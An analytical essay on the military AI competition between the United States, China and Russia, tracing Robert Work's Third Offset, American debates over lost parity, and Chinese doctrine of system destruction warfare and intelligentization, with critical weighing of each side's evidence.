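# Military AI and the Technological Competition between the United States, China and Russia

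## Battle networks and the claim that China and Russia had caught up

Military artificial intelligence is software that does military tasks that used to need human judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in a satellite picture, proposing which target to strike first or steering a weapon onto it. The United States, China and Russia have competed over it since the mid-2010s. This competition grew out of an older one over the ability to connect sensors, commanders and long-range guided weapons across a whole region. Much of what the three militaries want from AI makes sense only in light of that older competition.

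The American side of the story starts fairly clearly with Robert Work, a former Marine officer who was deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, from 2014 to 2017. In several speeches and interviews, he argued that China and Russia had almost caught up with the United States in battle networks and had spent heavily on ways to attack the American one. He proposed adding AI to the American network. Readers need some terms to understand exactly what he claimed and judge whether he was right.

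### The four parts of a battle network

A theatre-wide battle network consists of the linked sensors, command posts, weapons and supply that let a military find and strike targets across a theatre, the military word for a whole region such as Europe or the western Pacific. In Eliason's *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017), Work divided the network into four grids. A sensor grid watches the region. A command grid, which the Pentagon abbreviates to C4I for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence, interprets what the sensors pick up and carries orders. An effects grid attacks the enemy, usually with missiles, aircraft or guns and sometimes with a jammer. A logistics and support grid keeps the other three supplied and repaired. The longer abbreviation C4ISR adds surveillance and reconnaissance, so it covers both the sensor and command grids.

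Work's usual example was the British air defence of 1940, which he described at most length in Manea's *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (2018). Radar stations and human spotters were the sensors. Staff in underground command posts, linked by telephone and radio, worked out where the German bombers were heading. Fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons supplied the effects. Factories kept producing aircraft, and pilots who came down over Britain could often fly again. The network let an outnumbered air force put its short-range fighters in the right place at the right time, but the pilots still had to fight within sight of the enemy, with guns that mostly missed.

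Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. An American plan of the late 1970s for stopping a Soviet tank army in Germany relied on a long kill chain. An airborne radar would find an armoured column behind the front line, still a day or more from the fighting, and track it along its road. A command post would turn the track into coordinates, a commander would choose this column over the others, and the order would go to a missile battery or an aircraft. The weapon would release small guided munitions over the tanks. Sensors would then check the result, and any surviving tanks would go back on the target list. Each step was linked to the next by radio or computer, often both, and because the column kept moving, even a correct position would be useless if it arrived too late.

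### How to break one

Electronic warfare is the use of radio and radar energy to sense, jam or deceive an opponent, and the defense against such actions. It attacks the wireless links between a network's parts. A jammer can flood a radar receiver with noise, feed it false echoes or drown out the faint signals of navigation satellites. An opponent can also harm the network by listening, because every transmitter's signals reveal its position.

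Work drew his examples from the fighting in eastern Ukraine that began in 2014. Ukrainian commanders had told the Pentagon that they came under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of turning on their radios, as Work recounted in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). GPS jamming brought down Ukrainian drones, and jamming of proximity fuses, which burst a shell close to its target, turned shells into duds. In October 2016 Work offered an army audience a new adage, "if you emit, you die", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Remarks to the Association of the U.S. Army Annual Convention*. These accounts came from one party to the war, by way of an American official, and they concerned a front line rather than a whole theatre.

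In a cyber operation, an attacker enters computer networks to spy, disrupt them or prepare to disrupt them later. An intruder in the command grid might read plans, alter the tracks on a commander's screen or shut the system down at a critical moment. An intruder in the logistics grid might send ammunition to the wrong port. Jamming lasts only while the jammer transmits within range, whereas an intruder may need months of covert preparation and can lose access within hours if the defender notices.

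American equipment in 2016 was poorly prepared for either. In the audience question-and-answer session published as Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), Work said that during the Cold War the Pentagon had hardened every big battlefield system against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion and accepted the cost. Most of the equipment it owned by 2016 dated from before the cyber threat. Work said he would fix this before buying a larger force.

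The third way to attack American battle networks is to blind, jam or destroy the satellites they rely on for imagery, navigation and communications. This damages the sensor and command grids simultaneously. Chinese theorists have developed a doctrine called system destruction warfare, which aims to win by paralysing the opponent's network.

### Two offsets and a war in the Gulf

An offset strategy, in American usage, makes up for an opponent's numbers with better technology and new ways of fighting. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, he asked how many divisions it would take to deter a Soviet attack on western Europe. He was told about ninety, which he thought the country could not afford. The first offset instead relied on a much smaller army with battlefield nuclear weapons and an open threat to use them.

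That threat became less credible as Soviet planners redesigned their attack so that fast armoured groups would be deep in NATO's rear before its leaders could agree to use nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had also matched the American long-range nuclear arsenal, so a small nuclear war risked becoming a total one. According to Work's 2015 account, a Pentagon study that began in 1973 left the United States with two choices. It could make nuclear weapons more usable, with neutron bombs and smaller yields, or build conventional weapons that rarely missed. It chose the conventional weapons, together with the networks to aim them, and this was the second offset.

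The plan against the Soviet tank columns was part of the second offset. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built prototypes of the network's grids under the name Assault Breaker and demonstrated them in the early 1980s. A Soviet war game had already suggested in 1979 that such a network could break up an attack without nuclear weapons. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet General Staff, declared that guided conventional weapons could achieve roughly what tactical nuclear weapons did. Robert Work went further and credited the second offset with helping to end the Cold War. Ogarkov's statement is decent evidence that Soviet planners took the network seriously, but it is not evidence that they would have attacked without it.

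The Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, was the first real war in which the United States used the second offset, though only in part. Only about 8 per cent of the weapons that American aircraft dropped were guided, according to a figure Work gave at Brookings, and few units had the equipment to use them. He joked in November 2015 that more American bass fishermen than American soldiers owned GPS receivers at the time of the war, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*. But people remembered the nightly briefings, with film of a bomb landing in the exact centre of a bridge. By the Kosovo campaign of 1999, the guided share was several times larger.

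Work told Manea that the ease of the American victory alarmed both Russia and China, and that both set out to get the same kind of network and weapons. The American network also became a target for them, since Iraq had been able to do very little to it while it worked.

### What Work claimed in 2016 and 2017

Eliason published the most careful version of the parity claim in January 2017. In it, Work named three things the Pentagon was trying to offset. The first was distance. Most American forces are based in the United States, so an opponent in Europe or Asia would start with more forces in place. The second was that Russia and China had, by the Pentagon's estimate, "very nearly achieved" parity both in building theatre-level battle networks and in the range of their guided weapons. The third was the money they had put into cyber, electronic warfare and counter-space capabilities to take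 apart the American network.

Work did not always put it so carefully. In the army speech of October 2016, he spoke of "rough parity in battle networks and guided munitions". Later that month, at a Washington think tank, he said that the Chinese and Russian networks were "approaching parity with us", as European-Security's *Deputy Secretary* records. At Brookings in December, he said flatly that both countries had achieved parity, and a few minutes later that the United States put such networks together "better than anybody in the world". Two days before the Brookings event, as Pellerin reported in *Offset strategy depends on deterring great powers, Work says* (2016), he had said he was confident that Moscow and Beijing believed the United States still had an advantage. He explained that the Pentagon was worried about the trend over the next ten years.

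Some of the inconsistency in Work's statements comes from loose wording in his many speeches. The statements fit together better with a qualification he added after leaving office, when he told Manea that the two countries had reached parity "if only in their 'near abroads'", meaning the regions around their own borders. Neither could have run such a network off the coast of California, but neither needed to. If the United States has to cross an ocean to fight, a rival that is its equal within a thousand miles or so of home can keep American forces out of the region, or make it very hard for them to move once they are in. The Pentagon calls this anti-access/area denial.

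Work's claim was narrower than people tend to remember. He said that China and Russia were near parity with the United States in battle networks and the long-range guided weapons that go with them. He also said that they had invested heavily in electronic warfare, cyber operations and attacks on satellites, and in Brussels in April 2016, in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he went as far as calling them "quite good" at all three. He never said that they had matched American forces in every area, and at Brookings he listed lasting American advantages in personnel, in allies and in the ability of the army, navy and air force to fight as one.

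Work's public evidence did not fully support his claim. He pointed to Russian missile strikes in Syria from ships, submarines and bombers, to large exercises by the Chinese missile force, and to Ukraine. These examples prove that the components of a battle network existed, but not that either country could join them into one network across a theatre and keep it running while the United States attacked it. He may have had classified evidence. He was also an official promoting a programme, with roughly $12 to $15 billion in the next budget for war games, experiments and demonstrations.

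### Why the remedy was AI

The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises it, how to solve the problem. According to Work's summary for Eliason, the board recommended adding AI and autonomous systems to the American battle network to greatly improve its performance.

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) defines AI as the ability of computers to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as perception, conversation and decision-making. It calls a machine automated if it follows fixed rules without deviation, and autonomous if it can put together and choose between courses of action to reach a goal, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. Autonomy can be "at rest", in software that plans or advises, or "in motion", in robots and vehicles.

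"AI-enabled" therefore covers a wide range of systems. At the modest end, image recognition flags a missile launcher in a photograph for a human analyst. Decision-support systems go further, sorting information and proposing targets or plans to a commander. At the far end, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In Brussels, Work even called a car's cruise control artificial intelligence, although it is automation under the board's distinction. A count of "AI-enabled" systems in any military means little without the definition used to compile it.

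The board's members thought that autonomy would pay off where decisions must be very fast, where there is too much data, where communications are intermittent, or where many units must act together. These conditions are close to those of a network under attack. A drone that can carry on alone is still useful if jamming cuts its link. If sixty missiles arrive at two or three times the speed of sound, nobody has time to sort them by hand. Two DARPA projects aimed to let a machine work out countermeasures to unfamiliar enemy signals during the flight. Previously, an aircraft that met a new signal had to bring a recording home, and engineers would produce a countermeasure some time later.

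The board was less sure than the speeches suggest. Its members judged that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value but conceded that this was difficult to quantify. Work said at the 2015 forum that every member had told him they believed it but could not prove it. The board also found that the great majority of the Pentagon's unmanned systems still ran by remote control.

The Third Offset Strategy set out to put five technologies into the network:

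1. Learning machines, which find patterns in more data than analysts can read or respond faster than a person can. Work liked to describe software that had traced a Russian missile launcher through social media posts around the time of the shooting-down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014.
2. Human-machine collaboration, in which the computer prepares a decision and a person takes it. The model was a chess tournament of 2005 that two amateurs with three ordinary computers won against grandmasters and supercomputers.
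3. Assisted human operations, meaning wearable electronics, helmet displays and perhaps exoskeletons for individual soldiers.
4. Human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles fight together, as the army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone already did.
5. Network-enabled autonomous weapons that can survive jamming and cyber attack, along with very fast weapons such as hypersonic missiles and lasers.

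Work told Manea that each of the five technologies could go into each of the four grids. In his 2015 speech he described a kill chain that uses several of the technologies at once. A commander fires seven missiles at a group of warships. One climbs high to monitor the ships' defenses, detects something that is not in its library and reports back. A learning machine suggests a response, the commander approves a change, and new software goes into the next seven missiles before launch. Work admitted in the same speech that many people in the Pentagon doubted that anyone could build and protect such a network.

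They had three reasons. First, the example depends on a data link that works during electronic warfare, and the rivals had spent money on ways to disrupt such links. Second, an intruder who gets into learning software can train it to make mistakes, a danger on which Work had already asked the board for a second study. Third, the technology came from commercial companies that sold worldwide. The Soviet Union could not follow the Americans into microelectronics in the 1970s, but China could buy or copy much of what the Pentagon now wanted. Work accepted this last point, saying in remarks reported by USNI News that the new lead might last only five years and that the United States would have to keep moving faster than its followers.

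In public he was firm that humans would make every offensive decision to kill. Machines could act alone in cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence, where people are too slow, and the navy's Aegis air-defence system had had an automatic mode since 1986. Yet at Brookings he also described an autonomous weapon that goes out with a ranked list of seven kinds of target and hits whichever it finds. He counted that as human control because a person had written the list, but the weapon is offensive and, under the ordinary definition, autonomous.

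Work expected China and Russia to hand over more to machines than this. The Soviets had intended their version of the battle network to become fully automatic, and he supposed that authoritarian governments would prefer machines to their own junior officers, whom they distrust. He called this a hypothesis. His evidence was the Soviet precedent and one remark by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, that a fully robotic unit might be possible in the near future.

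## Two American views: the lead is gone, or the rivals are overrated

After leaving the Pentagon, Work kept making his case and grew more pessimistic. Other Americans who study the same forces think China and Russia look stronger on paper than they would be in a war. Few people hold either view without qualification, and some of the best evidence for the second comes from people who hold the first.

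### The argument from a lost lead

Work makes his argument most fully in *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), written with Greg Grant for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grant had been his special assistant and had helped him develop the Third Offset Strategy, according to Small Wars Journal's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025). The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, then took up the argument and proposed a new strategy called Offset-X. *Offset-X* (Lynch, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out the forces the strategy would need, and *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) updates it. Work sits on SCSP's board of advisers and Grant helped to write the 2023 report, so some of the agreement between these documents comes from shared authorship.

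The argument has four premises:

1. The United States deterred larger armies by having better weapons and networks. The bigger its advantage looked, the better it deterred.
2. China and Russia have copied the things that gave the advantage, or have learned to break them.
3. The next advantage will come from AI, because war is becoming too fast, and too full of data, for people to run unaided.
4. An opponent who thinks the United States has fallen behind may decide that it can win. Slow adoption of AI therefore invites war.

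The best evidence for the first premise comes from the Soviet defence minister Dmitri Ustinov. *The Next Offset* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, quotes him telling his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the military balance was "at the moment not in our favor". Ustinov blamed Assault Breaker and other American programmes. He was talking to allies and had no obvious reason to flatter the Americans, so he probably meant it. Work and Grant add that the premise matters most against nuclear powers. If conventional deterrence weakens, a rival may probe more boldly, and a clash that starts that way could turn nuclear.

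### An offset strategy with Chinese characteristics

For the second premise, Work and Grant argue that China has pursued its own offset strategy, aimed at American technology rather than at numbers.

They date the start to 1993, when President Jiang Zemin, with the Gulf War fresh in mind, told the PLA to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". Two humiliations sped up the effort. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft-carrier groups towards Taiwan during Chinese missile tests, and the PLA could not track them. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington blamed wrong coordinates, but Beijing did not believe that such a good network could make that mistake.

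Work and Grant divide the strategy into three phases. In the first, the PLA looks for ways to fight from a position of technical inferiority. In the second, it reaches rough parity in guided weapons and battle networks, which might be enough to keep the Americans out of a war near China's coast. In the third, it gains outright superiority and can push American forces far out into the Pacific. Five lines of effort run through the phases. Work described them more concretely in an October 2018 interview, published as *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019).

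1. **Espionage and civil-military fusion.** China steals designs and draws civilian industry into military work. Work cited a Pentagon study which found that the two countries take about equally long to engineer a new fighter, but that theft saves China much of the research and prototyping beforehand.
2. **System destruction warfare.** According to Work, some Chinese electronic warfare system covered every node and link of the American battle network.
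3. **Attacking effectively first.** The PLA builds missiles that outrange American ones and plans to fire them in large salvoes at the start. A missile force is easier to build and train than an air force, and it gives less warning before it strikes.
4. **"Assassin's mace" weapons.** China keeps some weapons secret until war breaks out. It has shown others to deter, such as the DF-21 missile for use against aircraft carriers.
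5. **Leadership in AI.** China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to put it to military use. Work thought it had already drawn level in computer vision, machine learning and language processing.

Work and Grant reconstructed this strategy and its phases from Chinese military writings, the PLA's purchases and hindsight, and they concede that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims in these terms. A country that was getting rich quickly would probably have bought missiles, stolen designs and studied AI even without a master plan. But the second premise does not depend on there having been a plan, only on China having the capabilities. Work and Grant also make a good point about resources. The Soviet economy at its height was about 40 per cent of the size of the American one, while China's had reached 63 per cent by 2017, so China may be able to keep up where the Soviet Union could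 not.

### From near parity to "speed wins"

American warnings became more severe after 2019. Lynch and colleagues wrote that the United States faced the prospect of conventional defeat for the first time in decades, and that a gap in deterrence might open between 2025 and 2030. SCSP had also written that war between great powers was becoming more likely. Lyons and colleagues begin with a story, which they label hypothetical, about an American defeat over Taiwan in 2027. Months of Chinese exercises wear out American ships and make American forces less alert, and then China launches cyber attacks, drones and missiles at the same time. The story is useful mainly as a record of their fears.

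They turn to AI because, they argue, no commander could direct a million drones without software, and an army that improves its software and tactics overnight will beat one with a purchasing cycle of several years. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar case in September 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *US military must adapt as formations will be 'hunted' by autonomous systems*). In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) goes further, arguing that the United States lost its 2026 war with Iran, which it should have won, because it had neither large drone forces nor the AI to run them.

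By then the fourth premise was official policy. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the renamed Defense Department, signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", which in AI research means a system that does not quite do what its makers intend. He wanted the newest commercial models available to the military within thirty days of public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in testing and contracting now count as operational risks.

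Hegseth, though, wrote that the American military "must build on its lead", not that the lead was gone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in August that American superiority would be in danger if the country failed to lead in AI. RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026) reported this conditional remark under a headline saying that China might overtake the United States. The recommendation has stayed the same for a decade while the assessment has moved from near parity, to looming defeat, to a lead worth extending. Sceptics may well find that suspicious, but the assessments do not contradict each other, because a country can lead in AI and still be outgunned near Taiwan. Still, the Pentagon's statements of 2026 are weak support for the claim that the lead has gone.

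### The argument that the rivals are overrated

The sceptical case is more scattered, and nobody in the debate has given it a manifesto like Offset-X. Assembled from its parts, it goes like this:

1. Equipment is not effectiveness. What counts is what a force can do with its equipment under attack, and that depends on command, training, trust and upkeep.
2. Chinese and Russian forces are weak in exactly these things.
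3. Published assessments dwell on new ships, missiles and drones, which are easy to count, and neglect the rest.
4. They judge American forces by their known faults, which auditors and reporters publish. Nobody publishes the PLA's.
5. The comparison therefore flatters the rivals, and policies that rest on it overreact.

Work himself gave an example of the first premise. In the 2018 interview, he recalled that American air-to-air missiles in Vietnam hit far less often than anyone had expected, and he thought some weapons on both sides would also underperform in a future war.

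Lynch and colleagues concede most of the second view, that America's rivals are overrated. In their account, the PLA lacks the experience and trust its services need to fight together, its political system seldom rewards initiative, and its officers depend on detailed advance plans. CSIS adds corruption, trouble supplying forces far from the coast, difficulty finding American submarines, and "peace disease", a Chinese term for having fought no serious war since fighting Vietnam in 1979.

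Russia offers a stricter test of the claim that the rivals are overrated, because its army has been fighting. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, wrote that the war in Ukraine had shown Russia's ability to combine its different arms. By June 2026 Ferguson was describing an army that could no longer advance against a much smaller country, and he blamed incompetence and corruption. Although Ferguson thinks American forces are dangerously obsolete, he puts Russia in the worst position of all the major powers. This is the best evidence the sceptics have, though it applies less to China, whose industry and technology are far stronger.

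On the third premise, Ferguson's comparison of drone numbers is also an example of how counting can mislead. He compares a Pentagon plan for 300,000 drones by 2027 with the 8 to 15 million that Chinese manufacturers may produce in 2026, but the Chinese figure is for manufacturers as a whole, not for the PLA. He supports his claim that China leads in swarm-control software by citing displays of more than 30,000 drones flying together, which are impressive but took place without any jamming.

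Work's answers in the same interview illustrate the fourth premise. Asked where each side was most vulnerable, he went through a report by the Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits for Congress, on how easily intruders could get into American weapons. He could say only that Chinese systems had the same general kinds of weakness. The details were classified, he had not seen recent assessments, and he could not tell whether China was more or less vulnerable. In 2026 the same auditors found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, as reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of a similar staffing shortage in the PLA.

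But secrecy hides strengths as well as faults, so the fourth premise is a better reason for uncertainty than for confidence. The sceptics also get only limited support from CSIS. It concluded that in the mid-2010s there had been "no actual offset", because neither rival yet had a significant advantage to offset. It cited worldwide defence budgets as evidence, but these do not really address a claim about the regions near China's and Russia's borders. CSIS also thinks that the situation has since changed and that the United States is now losing deterrence around Taiwan.

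### Hasik's objection: no theory of victory

James Hasik, who taught at the Pentagon's National Defense University, accepted that China and Russia had serious local advantages but criticized the Third Offset as a remedy. He argued that a strategy needs an economical theory of victory, an explanation of how the things one buys would make the enemy lose or give up, whereas the Third Offset had a list of technologies. Work insisted that it was also about new ways of fighting and organizing, but Hasik noted that Work's April 2016 speech in Brussels was almost all about AI and autonomy.

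Hasik doubted that these technologies would offset anything. China's advantages are numbers and distance, and robots help with distance only if large forces of them are stationed in Asia and Europe all year. AI can speed up the decision to shoot at incoming missiles, but a ship still carries only so many interceptors, and each often costs more than the missile it stops.

He also doubted that the advantage would last, since, as Work had admitted, China has access to the same commercial technology. Elbaum (2026) similarly argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can copy the logic of the publicly released models the Pentagon's systems rely on, without breaking into the Pentagon. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

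Worse, the new technology might help China more than the United States. The British battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made every older battleship obsolete. Because Britain owned a great many of those, Germany gained some hope of catching up. American forces fighting overseas depend on ports, airbases, supply dumps and carriers, all of which will be good targets for cheap autonomous weapons once everyone has them.

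Hasik suggested a distant blockade of China's sea trade instead. It would keep American ships out of range of most Chinese missiles, need no new technology and aim for a stalemate in which both sides return to roughly where they started. This is at least a theory of victory, but a blockade works slowly, and CSIS argues that the United States would have hours or days to prevent a Chinese fait accompli in Taiwan.

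Both camps have since absorbed some of the criticism. CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020) called for a concept of how to fight, built around human-machine battle networks, and Lyons and colleagues called for a new warfighting concept in 2025. CSIS still complained in 2025 that enthusiasm for technology had crowded out sound operational concepts. Its own proposal is to sink the invasion fleet, and it chooses weapons for that purpose.

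### What each side tells the other

Those who think the United States has lost its lead tell sceptics that proof will come only in war. Work argued in 2018 that satellites could count Soviet forces during the Cold War, but AI sits inside command systems and weapons, and nobody will know how good it is until somebody uses it. He recommended following the politician's rule of always assuming you are losing. Lynch and colleagues add that the Pentagon's own guidance allows five to fifteen years for redesigning a force, so a country that waits for the evidence before starting will have to fight with the force it already has.

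The point about time is strong, but the rule about losing is much weaker because no evidence could count against it. If a Chinese capability fails to appear, the rule implies that China must be hiding it. The rule also treats overreaction as only a waste of money, whereas Hasik worried that the wrong investment can also set off a costly arms race.

Sceptics answer that alarm helps win funding, since an official who reports that the lead is safe has no case for a new programme. After warning of a "closing window", Lyons and colleagues ask for an innovation budget of at least 1 per cent of the Pentagon's total, rising in later years, along with a new command and a Digital Warfare Corps.

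That is a reason to check the alarmists' evidence, but it does not make them wrong. Not every warning leads to more spending, either. Work complained that the armed services would rather buy new aircraft and ships than do the dull and expensive job of protecting old ones from intruders. If budgets distort how people judge threats, people probably exaggerate the threats that call for new purchases and neglect those that call for repairs.

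### The facts in dispute

Motives aside, the two camps disagree about several things that evidence could settle, at least in part:

- Do Chinese and Russian sensors, command posts and missiles still work as one network while an opponent attacks it?
- How well do Chinese and Russian jamming and cyber operations work against American forces as they are now, rather than as they were in 2016?
- How much do corruption and inexperience subtract from the PLA's strength on paper, and how much has training put back?
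- How much AI does each military use in operations, as opposed to having announced or bought it?
- How long does an American lead in AI last before rivals copy it?
- Does a narrower technical gap make leaders in Beijing or Moscow readier to attack? The lost-lead argument needs a yes here, even if its holders are right about everything else.

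## The Chinese and Russian case: answering a stronger opponent

While American analysts argued over whether their country had lost its lead, the Chinese government acknowledged that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". It did so in its defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2019), which also accused the United States of having "provoked and intensified competition" and of pursuing "absolute military superiority". Russian officials say much the same about NATO. Both governments present themselves as the weaker party, forced to arm by a stronger opponent.

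The PLA does seem to believe that it is the weaker side, although governments have reasons to make this claim whether or not it is true. *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* (Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues, 2023) examines how the PLA judges itself. The study was done for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. It found that the PLA considers itself weaker overall, mainly because it has made limited progress in joining its forces into one system. The PLA's teaching materials repeat slogans such as the "Five Incapables", a list of things that many commanders cannot do, among them judging a situation, grasping what their superiors want and coping with surprises. An army is unlikely to teach its own officers such a list just to mislead foreigners.

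RAND finished that research in December 2021, and the PLA has improved since. China still spends much less than the United States. *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow, 2026), a briefing for the Pentagon's National Defense University, puts China's official budget at $281 billion, or more than $350 billion with hidden items. Adjusting for lower Chinese prices may add the equivalent of another $150 billion. Even then, the total is little more than half the US total of $901 billion.

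### China: how to paralyse a battle network

The PLA developed its theory of victory by watching the United States win wars. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia until it gave in, even though most of the Yugoslav army survived. Chinese officers concluded that a modern army can lose without being destroyed if the system that directs it stops working.

*Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018) reconstructs the theory from Chinese textbooks, journals and newspapers. PLA authors describe modern war as a contest between two "operational systems", each with five parts: command, firepower, reconnaissance, support and "information confrontation", which means attacking and protecting networks. The first four closely resemble Robert Work's four grids. The textbooks describe a system whose parts work together as 1 + 1 > 2, and one in which an important part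 has failed as 1 + 1 < 2. System destruction warfare aims to put the opponent in the second condition.

Planners first work out which parts the others depend on most. They then choose among four kinds of target, which Engstrom lists in rough order of importance, and attack with missiles, jammers or cyber operations. Suppose American satellites and patrol aircraft are searching for Chinese landing ships near Taiwan so that submarines and bombers can sink them.

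1. **Information flow.** The PLA attacks the data links and main network sites, above all the links to the command post. A patrol aircraft still sees the ships but cannot report them. PLA authors call a part in this state "information isolated".
2. **Essential elements.** These are the abilities the system cannot do without, such as command, reconnaissance, firepower and protection. Blinding the satellites would remove much of the Americans' reconnaissance even if every radio still worked. The textbooks give few details, perhaps because every opponent is different or because the subject is too sensitive.
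3. **Operational architecture.** The PLA strikes the physical nodes behind those abilities, including command posts, radar stations and launchers, until a whole network of them fails. This takes a great many accurate strikes over a wide area.
4. **Time sequence.** Every operational system runs through a cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation, which is the kill chain under another name. If the PLA sinks a submarine just before its firing order arrives, the Americans have to notice the loss, choose another weapon and start the cycle again. By then the landing ships have moved. A sudden retreat can have a similar effect, by leaving an attacker with nothing to hit.

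According to this theory, an opponent whose system has stopped working can no longer fight back and soon gives up trying. This gives the PLA the kind of theory of victory that Hasik could not find in the Third Offset.

The theory is weakest where it assumes that an enemy who loses the ability to fight will also lose the will. Iraq and Yugoslavia could not strike back at the American homeland and had little prospect of outlasting the United States, but a United States that had lost satellites and ships in a surprise attack might fight longer and harder. As Wuthnow points out, the theory also assumes that one's own system keeps working. When Engstrom wrote, much of the Chinese system existed only on paper, including the early-warning satellites described in the textbooks. The textbooks also gave the fairly traditional advice that a commander with the inferior system should make up the gap with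 numbers and put the best units into the main force.

### From mechanization to intelligentization

Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives an army engines, armour, ships and aircraft. Informatization links these into a battle network, and intelligentization builds AI into both the equipment and the network.

The PLA has not gone through the stages one at a time. In October 2017, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should basically complete mechanization by 2020, make progress on informatization and speed up intelligentization (Bresnick, 2024, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*). In the 2019 white paper, the government admitted that mechanization was still unfinished. It wanted to complete modernization by 2035 and have "world-class forces" by mid-century.

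There is an argument for starting the third stage before finishing the first, although it sounds reckless. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors on the bend, as a slower racing car can sometimes do when the leader has to brake. Liu had served on the staff of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. His argument is Hasik's point about the *Dreadnought* from the perspective of the country that is behind.

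But the stages depend on each other. An AI system meant to pick out targets across a theatre needs the data that an informatized force would supply. Bresnick also notes that the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war and deliberately keeps its definitions vague.

Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership. He called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and further work on the "network information system", to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He expected the network and the AI to be developed together. He also demanded rigorous testing under combat conditions, more effort against corruption and the party's "absolute leadership" over the armed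 forces. Nine years after his first call for an intelligent military, the speech reads more like a list of unfinished work than a claim that China has overtaken its rivals.

### What PLA authors want from AI, and what worries them

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) reviews more than a hundred articles from sixteen journals and newspapers connected with the PLA. It identifies four main hopes for AI in the kill chain: that it will run through every component, combine information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, let many machines work together, and keep data moving. These qualities would also make a network harder to paralyse, and the PLA wants AI partly to protect itself against the kind of attack it plans to make.

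The most ambitious hope is for a "command brain", an AI system that would help direct a battle. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), Nouwens describes AI-assisted battlefield command as the next development that PLA researchers foresee, though a distant one. Better simulations would give practice to officers who have never fought and produce data to train the command brain.

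Nouwens adds a political motive. If corruption continues among senior officers, party leaders may turn to AI in command to bypass people they do not trust. Work had guessed the same about authoritarian governments in general. However, PLA commanders share authority with political commissars and party committees, and units make decisions by consensus. A machine that recommends an attack in seconds and cannot explain why would fit badly with that system, and party leaders who insist on absolute control may not want to give any of it to software.

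Chinese specialists also show little readiness to trust the machines. Bresnick, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of them, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. One group at Tsinghua, one of China's best universities, wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an overstatement.

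Their complaints are quite specific:

- **Data.** Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still keeps some of its records on paper and seldom digitizes them. The PLA's long peace has left it with little combat data, and its exercises are smaller and gentler than real battles. Even data from a real battle would be difficult to label, because the enemy would be trying to deceive the sensors.
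- **Sensors.** An official of the Chinese sensor industry's own association judged its products well below the best foreign ones. Other authors worried about telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters and about detecting anything underwater. Some suggested using very large numbers of mediocre sensors instead.
- **Testing.** Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the PLA lacks common standards for the tests it could do. A drone that works alone must also be tried as part of a swarm, and then with the network that serves it.
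- **Trust.** Neural networks, the software behind most modern AI, give answers without reasons that a commander could check. An opponent can fool them with specially altered inputs or corrupt their training data. Several authors feared that such errors could start or widen a war.

The experts also doubted that the PLA's data links could carry enough information or survive jamming. The Pentagon has many of the same problems, but Bresnick thinks those with data, sensors, standards and testing may be especially serious for the PLA.

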